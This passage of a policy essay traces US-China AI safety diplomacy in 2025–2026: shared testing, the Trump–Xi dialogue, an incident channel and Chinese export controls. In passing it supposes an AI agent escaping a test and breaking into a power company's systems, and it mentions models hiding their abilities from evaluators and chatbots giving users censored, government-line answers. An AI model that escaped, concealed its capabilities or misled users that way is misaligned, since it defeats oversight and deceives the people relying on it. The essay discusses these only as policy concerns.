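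Asia Society warns, however, that an arms control framework may not work if the two sides want to agree on how companies test and release frontier models. Unlike missiles, which governments own, most of the leading models belong to private companies that earn money by letting people use them.

### What rivals can share without giving away capability

Some safety research is too useful to a rival to share. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) argue that the danger of working with a rival depends on the subject. They consider whether joint work could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give one side an opportunity to harm the other. They conclude that research on verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation.

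Verification mechanisms let one side check that the other is keeping a promise, for example that a data centre is not training a model above an agreed size. Working on them together helps because neither government would trust a checking device that the other had designed alone. Protocols are common procedures, such as what to include in an incident report, and sharing a procedure like that does not make anyone's model more powerful.

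Tests for dangerous capabilities are harder to share between countries, because a developer could use the scores to make a model better at a dangerous task. Sheehan told ChinaTalk that learning to test for an ability may indirectly help someone build it, and that specialists disagree about how serious this risk is. He still thinks governments could share fairly high-level information about how they test.

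Sheehan also argues that helping China improve its tests is in Americans' own interest. In his view, Chinese laboratories' testing for frontier risks is far below the American level, partly because Chinese companies must already pass so many compulsory checks that they add few voluntary ones. If a Chinese model could cause harm anywhere in the world, better Chinese tests would benefit Americans even if no American saw the results. Improving tests within each country also avoids most of the secrecy problem, since each government can keep its findings to itself.

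### Does "safety" mean political control?

Evidence supports the suspicion about Chinese "safety." An article by Alex Colville for China Media Project disputes the view, held by some Western researchers and developers, that the two sides now worry about the same things. It cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who had written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." Others had pointed to the safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024. Colville found that ten of these companies had also contributed to the standards that put "core socialist values" at the top of the list of AI risks.

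Colville then asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The responses from Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models contained no programmes, only statements about the government's efforts to preserve the culture of every ethnic group. Alibaba's model listed some programmes but also recommended government-sponsored ones. Asked about Taiwan, Zhipu's model answered that there was no such thing as a "democratization process" there. Zhipu regularly sends people to international AI safety meetings.

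The two sides use one word for different things, but that is only part of the problem. Some Western lists of catastrophic AI risks include AI that helps authoritarian governments manipulate information, and so count China's content controls as a danger to prevent. Colville still thinks scientists and policymakers are right to seek dialogue on catastrophic risks.

His tests show that Chinese companies censor their models, but a company can do that and still take the risks of weapons or loss of control seriously. The stronger part of the objection is that the Party has power over the Chinese participants in the talks. A Chinese scientist may sincerely want to exchange test results but be unable to if the Party objects.

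In 2025, Fu Ying argued that cooperation on AI safety must rise above geopolitical interference. That is a good reason for governments to keep meeting, but it does not tell foreign officials what the Chinese side will consider unsafe. Naming specific dangers is more practical. Two governments can agree to check whether a model helps people make nerve agents without agreeing about Taiwan, whereas a joint promise of "AI safety" could later be used to defend censorship. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, Fu herself called for cooperation on catastrophic risks from AI, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

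### The dialogue agreed in May 2026

Gewirtz said that Mythos made the Trump administration see dangerous capabilities as a present problem and take AI safety more seriously. Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Four days later, the foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* counts AI among the important subjects that the leaders covered only lightly.

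The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks should keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as criminals and terrorists. Fudan University notes that this moved the discussion away from military rivalry and towards a threat both governments could agree on. Lu had identified much the same common interest a year earlier. Security language helps cooperation here because no government wants a criminal gang to have the best hacking tools.

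The two countries' common interest in keeping AI from terrorists may be weaker than it looks. Sheehan suggested, as a "half-baked take", that Chinese officials worry less than Americans about foreign terrorists because the outside enemy they fear is usually the United States. Gewirtz disagreed, pointing to the Party's habit of planning for the worst. He thought Chinese officials had been less concerned about AI and weapons because they doubted that AI added much to what people could already do. If he is right, tests showing that it does could change their minds, but if Sheehan is right, better evidence about terrorists might not be enough.

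Bessent also said that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", and that it would put American best practices and values into AI and spread them around the world. A Chinese official could hear this as politics presented as a technical standard, much as an American hears Chinese talk of "safety".

### What Chinese experts wanted from the talks

AI Safety in China collected the views that Chinese experts published around the time of Trump's visit. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Fu's centre at Tsinghua, thought a sweeping agreement was unrealistic and wanted the two countries to work on narrow problems where they clearly shared a risk. Her suggestions included technical exchanges on safety testing, exercises based on AI emergencies, and ways to communicate about incidents. She warned that one country might mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate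 attack.

That warning concerns both loss of control and military rivalry. If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company's computers, China's security services would have to decide quickly whether to blame the American company or the Pentagon, and a wrong guess could start a conflict. A warning from Washington would help them decide, even if they regarded the United States as an enemy.

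Sun Chenghao, from the same centre, proposed extending the Lima statement to Britain, France, Russia and other nuclear powers, and working out in more detail how to assess and control the risks. He considered a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic, so China and the United States would have to agree on red lines. He also wanted the two countries to assess risks that cross borders, including loss of control over AI agents. Sun's proposal shows how the arms control model can help, by using an established security agreement as a starting point for addressing frontier risk.

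CICIR, the think tank close to the security authorities, made the broadest case for cooperation. Its essay of 13 May cited the International AI Safety Report and warned that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social security problems, among others. CICIR concluded that only China and the United States had the capacity and influence to lead other countries towards effective governance. An essay by its scholars in December 2024 had not explicitly discussed loss of control, but CICIR now used the risk to argue for working with China's main rival.

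This is the best evidence that security language can help officials justify dialogue. An official who wanted to talk to Americans about runaway AI could cite CICIR, one of China's most respected security institutions. But Xi had already agreed to raise AI with Trump, or was about to, so CICIR may have been supporting a decision the leadership had made.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University accepted talks on cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and autonomous systems that escape control, but warned that AI security "should not become an all-purpose justification for securitizing civilian AI". She did not want it used to restrict open-source models, cloud services, scientific exchange or the movement of researchers. She also rejected any arrangement in which China passively accepted tests or rules defined by the United States alone. She had American restrictions in mind, but China's own government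 could also use security to justify restrictions on civilian AI.

### Trade officials start the talks

Bessent had expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks of the May summit, but the first round did not take place until September. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the dialogue was part of the eighth round of economic and trade consultations, under the mechanism that also covers tariffs.

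So the new dialogue began among trade negotiators. This avoided one danger of the security framing but created another problem, because trade negotiators do not fill what Asia Society calls an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments, where the people who can test a frontier model lack political power. The US centre that tests models cannot block a release, and China has no body with clear authority to evaluate frontier risk.

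The setting also tied safety to chips. The Carnegie Endowment discusses a "chips for safety" bargain, in which the United States would ease its controls on advanced chips if China made stronger safety commitments. Fudan University calls chips the most practical test of whether either side is sincere about the dialogue. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, by contrast, McGuire expects Beijing to negotiate in bad faith and wants Washington to combine narrow talks with "maximum pressure" through export controls. Any of these approaches could leave the engineers waiting for an agreement on something other than safety.

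Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that unrelated disputes derailed earlier US-China efforts, or that the two sides spent them airing grievances. Unofficial talks were less exposed to these problems. Ruwitch (2026), in *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, describes an informal network of think tanks and universities where experts from both countries discussed shared dangers.

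### American calls for a slowdown

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown in AI development. He also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a "significant national security risk", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI also slowed his company's work, and wrote that competitive pressure on America did not justify recklessness.

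Many Chinese advocates had for years asked for more caution, but Beijing rejected the American calls and Global Times attacked them. In mid-September the foreign ministry said that spreading narratives about an AI threat served nobody's interests, according to a headline on a Chinese local news site. That wording could refer to warnings about runaway AI or to American claims about the threat from Chinese AI.

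Chinese state media were already suspicious of American motives. Kimmel mentions an opinion article that accused Washington of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. According to Asia Times (2026), state media and commentators in China said the Trump administration had asked for talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage.

These reactions come closest to the feared shift from seeing a shared hazard to seeing a hostile rival. Chinese commentators judged a safety proposal mainly by which country would gain from it. They had some reason to, since Amodei had presented Chinese progress as a danger in the same announcement. A Chinese reader could conclude that the Americans would slow down only while they stayed ahead.

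The formula that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security was also an argument against a slowdown, even one that both countries joined. By describing AI risk as a national security matter, frontier-risk advocates had enabled their opponents to use this argument against them.

### The September summit

Ten days before Xi arrived in Washington, the security minister, Chen Yixin, named American models among the threats to China. This domestic message did not stop Xi from using cooperative language with Trump. He told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that the development of AI is always under human control", ABC News reports. The phrase is very close to the clause from the 2021 Ethical Norms.

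By the end of the visit, the two sides had agreed to hold the next round of their dialogue in November and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on communication in military crises. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, but quotes analysts as saying that working groups could keep disputes from getting worse.

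Three days after the visit, according to Xinhua, the foreign ministry said that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI, but that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States. China could therefore discuss dangerous incidents with Washington without giving up its claim to speak for countries outside those talks.

The incident channel is a typical arms control measure, and both Xiao and Cai had proposed something like it in May. But secrecy could do real harm here. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Bessent wanted either side to be able to warn the other promptly of serious incidents with its models. Neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

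A useful warning would need to describe what the model did and how it got out. That might reveal a weakness in the developer's security, or an ability that the developer's government would prefer to hide. In July Chinese officials discussed making it an offence under the National Security Law to steal or leak a Chinese company's AI technology, according to RANE's *China* (2026). Such an offence would help protect dangerous models from thieves, but without a clear exception for reporting accidents, it could also make engineers afraid to give foreigners the details they needed.

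### The October export controls

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed new controls on the export of 40 technologies. Of these, 23 are in AI, including technologies for models, agents and computing clusters. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) presents the revision as a "necessary step" to protect national security. The draft would ban exports of the core technology behind large models trained on sensitive national data, and would do the same for agents that serve defence, core government work or key information infrastructure.

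The commerce ministry gave misuse as one reason, citing the recognised frontier risk that AI could write and modify malicious software by itself and so threaten critical infrastructure. But the exemptions fit that purpose less well. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that the proposal does not cover foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website, an app or a programming interface. It also does not cover technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, and the ministry promised simpler licences for other open-source exports.

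A foreign criminal could therefore still use many powerful Chinese models. The exemptions make more sense if China wanted to keep its most valuable methods at home while letting its companies sell AI services abroad. Analysts consulted by Global Times stressed the outflow of core technologies. Concordia AI likewise titled its analysis of the controls "not the end of open weight". Misuse may have been a real concern, but on this evidence, technological competition was at least as important a reason for the controls.

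Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the Chinese government called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any specific country. American policy may still have influenced the timing. In June the US Commerce Department used export controls to keep foreigners from using Anthropic's most advanced models, and less than a month later Reuters reported that Chinese officials were discussing limits on China's own models. The hacking ability of Mythos could explain both countries' actions.

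The effect on joint safety work would depend on the kind of test. A foreign institute could probably still test a Chinese model through its public interface, which the exemption covers. It might need a licence to receive the restricted technology required to look inside an unreleased model. Looking inside is especially useful for finding out whether a model is hiding its abilities, a problem TC260 had described a month earlier. The controls could therefore obstruct research on dangers that countries are asked to address under China's own framework.

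### Shenzhen and the remaining disputes

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He described the agreement once as covering "any military decisions" and once as covering only a "major military operation". The difference is large, because an army makes thousands of minor decisions, such as which drone image to examine first, for every operation it starts.

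In the same interview, Bessent said that America's technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. Chen had described American models in much the same way in September. The two governments thus treated each other's AI as a threat even though they agreed about human control.

At the APEC meeting in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation of AI while Xi called for joint work on the technology's security risks, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026), Michelle Ng of The Straits Times lists AI chips and export controls among the big disputes the meeting left unresolved.

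Only days before, on 16 November, the US Commerce Department had added to those disputes by further restricting China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. The same day, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about an agreement on AI supply chains between the United States and nine other countries. Mao Ning, the ministry's spokesperson, objected to drawing ideological lines and forming closed circles in AI, China News Service reported.

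### Framing, rivalry and American policy

Chinese advocates caused few of these setbacks. Before Geneva, chip controls made Beijing reluctant to talk, and a new American administration let the talks lapse in 2025. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that in November 2026 analysts blamed the strain on relations on new chip restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal and American politics. These events could have happened even if no Chinese scholar had called loss of control a national security matter.

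China's dialogue with Britain allows a rough comparison with the United States. In May 2025, a few months after Lu's essay, China dealt with both countries under the same security doctrine but held talks only with Britain. The main difference was that the Trump administration did not want talks. Britain was also a less important rival, so the comparison cannot show how security language affects talks with a country that China considers its main opponent.

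Rivalry also explains much of the remaining caution. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it hard for them to take aggressive action together. An American laboratory would hesitate to show China its best model regardless of how Chinese scholars described the danger.

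The framing probably did more harm where it gave officials a respectable reason for restrictions they already wanted. The October controls are the clearest example, since the commerce ministry could cite AI-made malware to justify rules that also protect Chinese technology from competitors. The advocates' influence on those controls is uncertain, however. The commerce ministry did not need them to point out that AI could write malicious code, because the security ministry had warned about AI-assisted cyberattacks since 2023.
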